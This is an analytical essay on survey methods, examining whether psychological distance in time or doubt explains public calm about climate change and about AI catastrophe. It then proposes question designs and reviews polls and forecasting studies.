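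Other researchers have reused the question. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, the comparison of four European countries, put it to every respondent but skipped the questions about social and geographical distance for people who denied that climate change exists. Deniers could therefore affect the results for time but not for the other two dimensions, so comparing time with the other two is unfair.

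Removing the word "never" does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements including "Climate change is happening now", to measure distance in time, and "Climate change is virtually certain to affect the world", to measure doubt. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will reject both. Another statement was that climate change will not change one's life "anytime soon", which a person could accept either because they think the change is far off or because they think it will never happen.

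It is therefore unsurprising that in their first survey, of 217 Australians, the temporal and hypothetical items correlated at 0.87, which means the two sets of answers shared about three quarters of their variation. But every pair of dimensions on that scale correlated at 0.76 or more, and spatial and social distance correlated at 0.89, so the result doesn't show a special link between time and doubt. Respondents' answers to all eighteen items seem to have reflected one general attitude to climate change.

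The sliders separated the dimensions better, though time and doubt still correlated at 0.62, more than any other pair. People who think an event is unlikely may also imagine it as far off, as construal level theory predicts. It is equally possible that people who expected no impacts chose "in the very distant future" because no other point on the time slider came closer to their view.

### Is scepticism a distance?

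Researchers disagree about whether scepticism is a kind of distance. Spence and colleagues treated it as one by including it in their uncertainty measure. Brügger and colleagues treated it as a general belief that people rely on more when they think about climate change from a distance. They defined it as the degree to which people believe in human-made climate change and its consequences, which is close to what a typical hypothetical-distance question measures.

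Distance and scepticism are very hard to separate in practice. Scores on the longer distance scale used by Wang and colleagues correlated with a separate scepticism measure at 0.79 in the first survey and 0.74 in the second. In the first survey, distance predicted whether people would give up time, money or effort for the environment, and scepticism did not clearly improve the prediction. The reverse was true for support for emissions cuts. When the researchers removed either measure from the analysis, the other became a significant predictor.

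This usually happens when two measures contain much of the same information, so it is almost meaningless to ask which one "really" matters. The replacement was less consistent in the second survey, where it appeared for policy but not for personal sacrifices.

Wang and colleagues considered whether hypothetical distance is simply scepticism. They doubted that the hypothetical items explained the overlap, because all the dimensions correlated so highly with one another. That argument isn't convincing, because if sceptics also reject the statements about time, place and people, scepticism will produce high correlations across all the dimensions, and the hypothetical items need not stand out. Keller and colleagues take the simpler view that a person who is uncertain about climate change will score high on both measures.

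An American and European survey of 306 people, described by Keller and colleagues, supports this reading. Verplanken, Marks and Dobromir used 16 items based on the British questionnaire and grouped them by the pattern of answers. This produced three groups, which they called proximal consequences, distant consequences and scepticism. Time did not form a group of its own.

### Studies that pull the dimensions apart

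Several studies in the review by Keller and colleagues reported results for individual dimensions of distance. The most useful one surveyed 587 Swiss school pupils, who saw climate change as spatially and socially distant but close in time. Most were sure it was real. Social distance and hypothetical distance (doubt that climate change is real) predicted their concern, but spatial distance did not. The few pupils who had doubts worried less.

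A large study of Germans and Americans by Fesenfeld and Rinscheid also found no link between dread and how close in time climate change seemed. People did feel more dread when it seemed geographically and socially close. The study avoided the "never" problem by separating people who saw climate change as serious today, people who saw it as serious only for future generations, and sceptics.

Some evidence suggests that distance in time mattered. Carmi and Bartal found that only Israelis who generally thought a lot about future consequences treated global warming as a priority alongside other risks. If people had seen it as a present danger, this trait should have made less difference. But people who think ahead may also read more about climate science and so have fewer doubts. In the Australian surveys, people who thought more about future consequences were also less sceptical, with correlations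 of −0.59 and −0.49.

Most experiments change more than one dimension of distance at once, so they can't show which dimension affects concern. For example, a typical "distant" message describes floods in another country. This changes both where the disaster happens and who it harms, and it may also make the disaster seem more plausible or more severe.

Wang and colleagues varied only distance in time in their experiment on 320 students in Perth. The students who saw a video of declining rainfall all watched the same map with different dates, so that severe drought seemed to arrive in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Later dates did not reduce engagement with environmental action and, if anything, were associated with more of it.

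*How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (Wang, Tan and Tsai, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far. They described five imaginary floods to each of 700 Republicans and varied every dimension independently. A flood could strike the respondent's own county or a faraway state, in one year or in ten, and could be "extremely likely" or "slightly likely". It could hit areas with many Republican voters or many Democratic ones. Some floods killed around 100 people, and others caused a handful of injuries.

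Social distance had the most consistent effect of the four. When the victims lived in Republican areas, support for climate policies and willingness to discuss them rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. More severe floods raised both by 3 to 10 points. Time, place and probability mostly made no clear difference, apart from some effects on support for flood defences.

This result is evidence against the importance of both time and probability. A shift from "slightly" to "extremely" likely is large, yet it barely affected what participants thought about climate policy. The evidence is limited, however, because all the participants were Republicans, for whom a flood among Democrats may involve party rivalry as much as distance. A gap of nine years is also short compared with the decades over which climate harms unfold. Finally, participants read before the scenarios that greenhouse gases cause climate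 change and increase the risk of floods, so the experiment varied doubt about one particular flood but not about climate change itself.

A separate dispute is whether reducing distance of any kind leads people to act. Lab Manager reports that 25 of the 30 experiments reviewed by van Valkengoed and colleagues failed to show that it does. However, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites a 63-country study in which an intervention to reduce distance strengthened belief that climate change is a threat more than ten other interventions did.

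### What is left of the contrast with AI

The evidence gives little support to the climate half of the claim in any of the three senses of "dominate". Most people in these surveys did not place climate change far in the future. In the British data, distance in time predicted concern less well than scepticism did, though flaws in the questions make the size of the gap unreliable. The two experiments that varied distance in time independently of the other dimensions give no sign that it was the dimension to change.

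A better version of the claim is that distance in time dominated how people thought about the *worst* of climate change. These studies barely test it, because nearly all of them asked when *any* effects would begin. Someone who told an interviewer in 2010 that Britain was already feeling the effects may have been thinking of a few wet summers, and may have expected the worst to come long after their own death. Maiella and colleagues mention earlier work in which people thought the impacts had begun but would become more severe later. Time could also have dominated people's thinking in the 1990s, before most of this research began.

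The same point makes the usual comparison with AI unfair, because "the effects of climate change" can mean a slightly warmer spring, which is far less severe than an AI catastrophe. If pollsters asked people when they would start feeling the effects of AI, very few would answer "never". Asked whether climate change will cause human extinction, many people might be as doubtful as they are about an AI catastrophe. A fair test would describe disasters of the same size and ask separately whether each will happen and when.

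The average level of doubt is probably still higher for an AI catastrophe than it was for climate change. By 2010 most Britons accepted that the climate was changing, and they could connect it with weather they had seen, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. But a higher average doesn't imply that doubt explains who is worried about AI while distance in time explained who was worried about climate change.

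The British figures also suggest that people were often calm about climate change because they expected it to be less bad than others said, rather than because they thought it unreal or far off. More people thought its seriousness exaggerated (40%) than were uncertain that it was happening (about 25%), so some of the 40% must have accepted that it was real. A person could hold the same view of AI, expecting lost jobs and more fraud but nothing that threatens humanity. A researcher who asked about the effects of AI would count that person as a believer who thinks the danger exaggerated, but one who asked about an AI catastrophe would record a large hypothetical distance, because the person would say that it will never happen.

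## How to ask people whether an AI catastrophe could happen

The share of people who seem to believe AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on the question. When Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, according to Longterm Wiki. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

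These results are compatible, since a person may think nuclear war is the likeliest end of humanity and still worry about AI. But neither result shows how many people doubt that an AI catastrophe could happen. Finding that out takes four questions, in this order:

1. "Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years?" People answer in their own words, and nothing earlier in the survey mentions AI.
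2. "Could AI cause human extinction in the next 100 years, even if the chance is very small?" The options are "yes, it could", "no, that is impossible" and "I don't know".
3. "What is the chance that it will?" The scale allows answers far below 1%.
4. "How sure are you?" People also give the lowest and highest chance they would find believable.

The open question has to come first because the other three put AI extinction into people's heads. People who answer "impossible" can skip the third question but should still get the fourth, since some of them may not be very sure. The event and the period should also stay the same throughout. A survey that starts with "extinction" and ends with "disaster" can't show whether people changed their minds or just answered about something milder. (The 100-year limit brings in beliefs about timing, which need questions of their own.)

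### What comes to mind

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain an open question like this. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. Only 9% would name AI, about as many as natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of such risks, had earlier asked its own open question and found similar shares for AI, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

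People chose AI more often when they saw it on a list. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let people pick up to three causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% picked AI or robots. Only 38% picked climate change, down from the 58% who named it in the open survey. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while people seem to have picked only about two items from YouGov's list. That alone should have lowered the share for every threat on the list. If AI's share had fallen in proportion to climate change's, only about 6% would have picked it. So seeing AI on the list seems to have nearly tripled its share, although the surveys took place in different years and the comparison is rough.

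Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. Some people may never think of AI as a way for humanity to end, yet find the idea plausible when somebody mentions it. Others may think of it but fear looking silly, and seeing AI on a pollster's list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

People who have never considered AI extinction matter for the hypothesis because they have no view on it, which is different from doubting it. If a pollster asks them for a probability, they might say 10%, and nobody would know that they had formed this opinion seconds earlier. Of the four questions, only the open one can reveal this.

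These early surveys are now mostly of historical interest, at least for the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory has since reported that 24% of the American public names AI without a prompt. That is more than the 16% who picked "robots / artificial intelligence" from a list of threats in an August survey by YouGov (2025). The old gap between prompted and unprompted answers may have closed, or even reversed. But the Observatory surveys only about 300 people at a time, so the margin of error is about five points, and it recruits them through the online panel Prolific, whose members may know more about AI than most people do.

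Researchers also have to decide which answers count as mentions of AI. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology", and Rethink Priorities likewise put general mentions of technology in a separate category. A change in this rule between two surveys could easily look like a change in opinion.

A serious weakness of the open question is that it doesn't show how likely people think each threat is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if three other threats seem more likely. Rethink Priorities found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They were also much less likely to mention climate change, so they may have mentioned AI only because they had an answer left to give.

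### Possible or impossible

In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that 13% of the population would answer exactly 0%. Some of these people surely think it is impossible, as Jon does, but others may think the chance is one in a million and have rounded it down. Asking separately whether it is possible distinguishes the two groups.

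The wording has to be quite blunt. On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is close to the right question, but "unrealistic" can mean either impossible or very unlikely, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably choose either answer. Adding "even if the chance is very small" removes most of that ambiguity.

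Some scales make it impossible to tell people who rule out a catastrophe from people who think it is very unlikely. The questionnaire for the Harvard talk on AI risk offered seven ranges of probability, and the lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Someone who thought the danger was impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 4%, even though a 4% chance of the end of humanity is alarming.

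When people are asked whether an AI catastrophe could happen, a "yes" is less informative than a "no". Many people will agree that almost anything *could* happen, so those who answer "yes" may include both people who think the chance is one in a billion and people who expect a catastrophe. Researchers have to ask for a probability to tell them apart.

### Chances below 1%

In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, American adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was about 15% and the mean was 26%. At face value, half of American adults thought the chance was at least 15%.

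Other surveys produced very different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a long forecasting tournament on existential risks, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. The gap between 2% and 15% may be partly because everyone in this sample had a degree. Asking about extinction from all causes may also have lowered their answers about AI, because the chance of extinction from AI can't exceed the chance from all causes.

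In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked them to state the chance of extinction as odds of "1 in X" instead. Their estimates were about a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. For a world of 8 billion people, that would lower the number of expected deaths from 160 million to 160.

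Nobody could hold both beliefs at once, so many of these people probably had no precise number in mind. Someone who thinks "almost certainly not" has to translate that into whatever format the survey offers. On a percentage scale, the smallest answer that looks normal is 1%, while in a "1 in X" format it is easy to write a million or a billion. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, one reader suggested that percentages anchor people to the range from 1 to 99. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's forecasters, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. Another reader objected that even a much smaller effect could change the experts' figures a great deal.

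Because the follow-up introduced both the odds and the examples at once, it doesn't show that the tiny numbers are people's real beliefs. The examples may have lowered the answers as much as the odds did. A person who has just read about several very rare events may assume the researcher expects another very small number.

One partial remedy is a ladder of answers, each written both as odds and as a percentage:

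- less than 1 in a million (below 0.0001%)
- 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 (0.0001% to 0.01%)
- 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (0.01% to 1%)
- 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 (1% to 10%)
- 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 (10% to 50%)
- more than 1 in 2 (above 50%)

A ladder also influences people's answers, because some will assume the middle steps are the normal answer. It is therefore safer to give a random half of the sample the ladder and the other half a blank percentage box, and to publish both results. If the two results differ by a factor of a thousand, the format has affected the answers more than people's beliefs have. It also helps to ask whether extinction caused by AI is more or less likely than extinction caused by an asteroid, because people can answer that without numbers.

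The choice of format matters a lot for the claim that doubt keeps people calm. Rethink Priorities has also estimated that 68% of American adults worry at most a little in their daily lives about possible negative effects of AI. If the median American really believes there is a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, doubt alone can hardly explain so much calm, because a 15% chance of losing everyone is still terrible. But if the median belief is closer to 1 in 50 million, doubt could explain nearly all of it. We can't tell which explanation is right from surveys that ask only for percentages.

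### How sure people are

A stated probability also doesn't show how sure someone is of it. Two people might both answer 10%, but one has read a lot about AI and would find anything between 5% and 20% believable, while the other picked a number almost at random and would accept anything from 0% to 80%. An ordinary poll records the same answer for both, though new evidence would probably change their answers by very different amounts.

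Psychologists, among them Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, have found that people often say "50" when they mean "I don't know". Someone with no idea can easily say "fifty-fifty" even about an event that would be astonishing. Researchers should therefore ask anyone who answers 50%, "Do you think it is as likely to happen as not, or do you have no idea?"

The Harvard questionnaire may have this problem. It labelled the range from 40% to 60% "roughly a coin flip", and the median answer before the talk fell in that range. If many of the people who chose that range had no idea, then some of the rise after the talk came from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than giving up their doubts.

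A "not sure" option lets people without an opinion say so, and it can considerably change the share who say they are concerned. In a YouGov (2026) survey from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 45% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned. In the Quinnipiac poll, just 2% of people fell outside the concerned and unconcerned groups, so part of its much higher figure for concern may come from people whom YouGov would have recorded as not sure.

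### What an average hides

Even good answers can mislead when a pollster reduces them to one number. Suppose 100 people give the chance of AI extinction. Forty say 0%, thirty say 1%, twenty say 10% and ten say 50%. The mean is

(40 × 0 + 30 × 1 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 7.3%

The median is 1%, because the people in the middle of the ranking are among the thirty who said 1%. A journalist could report that the public puts the chance at about 7%, that 70% of people put it at 1% or less, or that three people in ten see at least a 1-in-10 chance of extinction. All three statements would be true, but they would give readers very different ideas of what the public believes.

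The ten people at 50% contribute 5 of the 7.3 points. If they all meant "I don't know" and the pollster removes them, the mean falls to 2.6% while the median stays where it was. Now suppose instead that a different format leads the thirty people at 1% to write "1 in a million":

| Version of the survey | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 7.3% | 1% |
| Without the ten people at 50% | 2.6% | 1% |
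| "1 in a million" in place of 1% | 7.0% | 0.0001% |

The mean barely changes, but the median becomes 10,000 times smaller. The usual advice for lopsided answers is to quote the median, which protects against a few very high numbers but not against the effect that the Forecasting Research Institute found. It is better for pollsters to publish the whole distribution, including how many people called the event impossible and how many had no idea.

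### What recent polls have asked

Hardly any commercial poll uses all four questions. Most ask how concerned people are, or offer a few verbal labels for likelihood.

YouGov has the longest series of results on extinction. It asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it surveyed 20,810 adults in 2023. MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 result, and Longterm Wiki reports the 2025 results.

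| Date of the survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Like any question about worry, this one doesn't measure how likely people think the event is. Its place in the survey has also changed. It was the last of three questions in 2023, but in the results YouGov published for spring 2026, it comes after 29 others on AI, including ones on harmful weapons and the use of deadly force. Such questions could make people more worried before they reach the one on extinction.

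In early 2026 YouGov also asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI. It was slightly lower, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because the word "AI" brings a particular danger to mind.

Polls about likelihood vary even more. In an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted by YouGov, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" suggests more than an even chance, but people may use it for a 15% chance of something dreadful. If they do, this result and Rethink Priorities' median from 2023 could reflect similar beliefs.

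The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. These labels don't correspond to definite probabilities, and someone who thinks the chance of human extinction is 1% could fairly call that a significant risk. Some who chose "almost certain" may also have been expressing alarm more than making a forecast.

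These results weigh against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which most people think an AI catastrophe can't happen. When pollsters raise the subject, many Americans say it is a real danger. But none of these polls can rule out that they still think it very unlikely.

### Whether answers moved during 2026

Concern about extinction hardly changed in the first months of 2026. In YouGov's spring poll, 45% of respondents were concerned, which was no higher than in 2023 and two points above June 2025, a difference within the 3.8-point margin of error. Most of the recent rise came between March and June 2025.

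Autumn 2026 may have been different. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Other warnings from inside the industry followed and received wide news coverage. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* then reported that 61% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. A comparison with 2023 can't show how much of the increase among liberals came in 2026.

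YouGov also reported rising worry about AI in general, both in the United States (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and in Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). But Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53%.

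Concern about extinction probably rose in the autumn of 2026, at least among liberals. There is much less evidence that people's *probability* estimates rose. The Yahoo survey of 2025 and the *Politico* poll of 2026 used different wording and answer options, so the gap between 53% and 63% is not reliable evidence of a trend. All the September polls came within weeks of the warnings, and some of the worry may fade as news coverage declines.

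### "Too fast" is a different question

Several of the most quoted polls of 2026 are not about extinction. For one of them, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September about the pace of AI development. 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

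A person can think extinction is impossible and still want AI to slow down, for example because they fear for their job. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Someone else may take extinction seriously but oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they think a rival country would build the same systems with less care.

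Questions about general feelings have the same limitation. Pew regularly asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, about the same as in 2025 (50%) and 2023 (52%). Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% in 2023.

People who fear that AI will harm humanity may be thinking of people misusing it rather than of AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Treating AP-NORC's 64% as the share of Americans who believe in an AI catastrophe would count many people who mainly worry about their jobs or about what other people will do with the technology.

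## How to separate doubt about whether from beliefs about when

Questions about the chance of an AI catastrophe usually come with a deadline, such as 2050 or 2100. Someone who gives a low answer may doubt that a catastrophe will ever happen, or may expect it after the deadline. A simple formula separates the two:

P(by year T) = q × F(T)

Here q is the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, and F(T) is the chance that it happens by year T, given that it ever happens. Hypothetical distance corresponds to a low q, and temporal distance to an F(T) that stays low for decades.

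Suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe. She also thinks that only the first decades of advanced AI are dangerous, so any catastrophe would come by 2050. Ben thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, but that if one ever happens, there is only a 10% chance it will come by 2050. They both then read that AI is advancing faster than they had thought, and Ben raises his 10% to 40%.

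| | Ann | Ben | Ben after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F(2050) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Answer for 2050 | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Ann's answer stays at 5% because her F(2050) is already 1, the maximum. Before the news, a pollster who asked only about 2050 would have recorded the same belief for both of them. Afterwards, the pollster might conclude that Ben had overcome his doubts about whether a catastrophe will happen, although he had few to begin with.

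### What a survey has to ask

Asking about a second date helps a lot. Suppose Ben's F(2100) was 0.6 before the news. He would then have said 5% for 2050 and 30% for 2100, while Ann would have said 5% for both. Dividing one answer by the other cancels q, so the ratio reflects only beliefs about timing. But Ben's two answers show only that his q is at least 0.3. To find out that it is 0.5, we would have to ask him how likely a catastrophe is to ever happen.

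Some people will give the same number for every date because they ignore the dates, and their answers will look just like Ann's. Researchers can check for this by asking different random groups about different dates. If the group asked about 2100 gives no higher answers than the group asked about 2050, either most people think like Ann or they are ignoring the dates. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking a follow-up question, "If it does happen, when would you expect it?"

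Surveys should offer "never" as a separate answer instead of placing it at the far end of a time scale, as the climate surveys do. Even then, what "never" means depends on the question. If a pollster asks by what year people expect a catastrophe, the natural answer is the year when the chance that one has happened passes 50%. For someone with a q of 0.4, the chance never reaches 50%, so "never" is the correct answer even though a 40% chance of catastrophe is very high.

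An older survey of AI researchers, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), handled this well. It asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, with a "never" box for each. Someone who gives years for 10% and 50% but ticks "never" for 90% must have a q between 0.5 and 0.9.

Asking people for a year can also hide their doubt. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked for the chance that AI would have subjective experience by certain dates, and for the year when that chance would reach certain levels. When members of the public were given dates, their median estimate was a 60% chance by 2100, but when they were given probabilities, their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. These answers conflict, although the study found no significant difference between the two formats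 overall. Perhaps asking when something will be almost certain leads people to assume that it eventually will be. It is safer to ask for the probability of catastrophe by fixed dates.

### How much of the sceptics' doubt was about timing

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing.

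They hardly persuaded each other. By the end, the concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country, which had recently scored about 5.7. The published report of 2024 gives these medians:

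| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

If we treat a thousand years as "ever", q is 0.4 for the concerned group and 0.3 for the sceptics. F(2100) is 0.35/0.4, or about 0.88, for the concerned group, and 0.076/0.3, or about 0.25, for the sceptics. The concerned group's probability for this century is 4.6 times the sceptics'. The difference in q accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the difference in timing for a factor of 3.5, so most of this disagreement was about when.

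The calculation is rough, because medians from separate questions need not add up to 100%, and those in the sceptics' column add up to nearly 110%. If we instead add the sceptics' medians for the three periods, their q is almost 0.4, and timing explains the whole gap.

This result may not hold for extinction. Comparing "20% against 0.12%" with "40% against 30%" changes the event as well as the period. At 2100, the ratio between the groups falls from about 170 to 4.6 because the broader question counts more outcomes. Only the further fall, from 4.6 to 1.3, comes from looking beyond 2100. The researchers did not ask for the chance of extinction alone over a thousand years, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement about extinction was about timing.

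The groups also seem to have had different disasters in mind. For this century, the sceptics gave a total of 6.5% to the two outcomes in which well-being collapses, about 1% to the loss of half the population, and well under 0.1% to extinction. The concerned group gave 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction, while the sceptics' median was 0.02%. Two people can agree that there is a 40% chance of something terrible and still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected, in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), that the focus on extinction might be misleading. Greenblatt thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

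The sceptics' arguments were partly about whether a catastrophe would happen and partly about when. Some expected robotics to lag behind or businesses to adopt AI slowly, which would only postpone the danger. One said in a call that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Others thought AI would remain a tool or people would keep it under control. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

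So even careful forecasters who seem to be saying "no" may partly mean "not yet". We shouldn't assume that the public resembles them, because the researchers picked these 22 people for their disagreement, and most people have never thought about the year 2450.

### What later forecasts add

Later work has not repeated the thousand-year comparison, but some of it is relevant to timing. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that superforecasters and experts had made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it doesn't show which side is right about catastrophe.

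A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), complicates the formula. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another for a world where it progresses rapidly.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
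|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two columns stay a factor of five apart between 2050 and 2100, though we might expect them to draw closer together by 2100 if faster progress only brought the same catastrophes forward. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. News that AI is arriving sooner can therefore also raise q, and it could reasonably have moved Ann as well as Ben. Some of the difference may still be about timing, since the forecasts stop at 2100 and catastrophes might come after that if progress is slow.

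A researcher who tells people about shorter timelines should therefore ask them for both q and the date again afterwards. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether a rise in concern came from a change in q or in the date.

### When people expect advanced AI

Many more surveys have asked when advanced AI will arrive than when it might cause a catastrophe. The American public expects advanced AI strikingly soon. In 2023, the median adult expected artificial general intelligence within two years and superintelligence within five, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025, found similar expectations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years,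 and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

| Who, and when they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US public, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2 years |
| US public, 2023 | Superintelligence | Median of 5 years |
| US public, autumn 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% say within 2 years |
| US public, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 49% say within 5 years |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
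| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |

Few people seem to think that advanced AI will never exist. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI, about 10% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey said "never", and about 19% thought that such AI already existed. A vendor's summary is a weak source, and better polls should publish their own "never" figures.

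The experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which separated whether from when, as polls on catastrophe should. Panelists first gave the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, then the year they would expect it if it came. The median of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which it arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when F, the chance of arrival by a given year in those cases, is 0.625. That happens between 2050 and 2065, since the experts put F at 0.75 by 2065.

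The same arithmetic shows how superforecasters' beliefs have changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 they gave artificial general intelligence a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050 and about a 75% chance by 2100. Less than 30% of the probability they gave to arrival this century therefore fell before 2050. By 2026 about half of that probability fell before 2047, while the chance of arrival this century had risen only to 80%. The definitions and the people differed, but superforecasters' beliefs about when seem to have changed much more than their beliefs about whether.

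Oddly, the public gives earlier dates than the experts even though it expects slower progress on concrete tasks. In the same 2026 survey, panelists forecast when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

A likely explanation is that people use the words differently. The 2026 survey defined "artificial general intelligence" as a commercial system that, in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone who finds a chatbot cleverer than most of their colleagues might reasonably say that general AI is nearly here or has already arrived.

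The experts' predicted dates may also be outdated. They answered in April and May 2026, when the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### Why a date for AI is not a date for catastrophe

For an AI catastrophe, q is the chance that advanced AI ever arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Jon, who thinks an AI catastrophe will never happen, may still expect superhuman AI next year. In that case, his first chance is 1 and his second is 0, so his q is 0.

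The forecasters in the 2023 exchange agreed on the first chance but were almost as far apart on the second. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, also found that people who differ on existential risk tend to start from different causal premises about how far people can design safe behaviour into a system, or whether dangerous behaviour may emerge from it.

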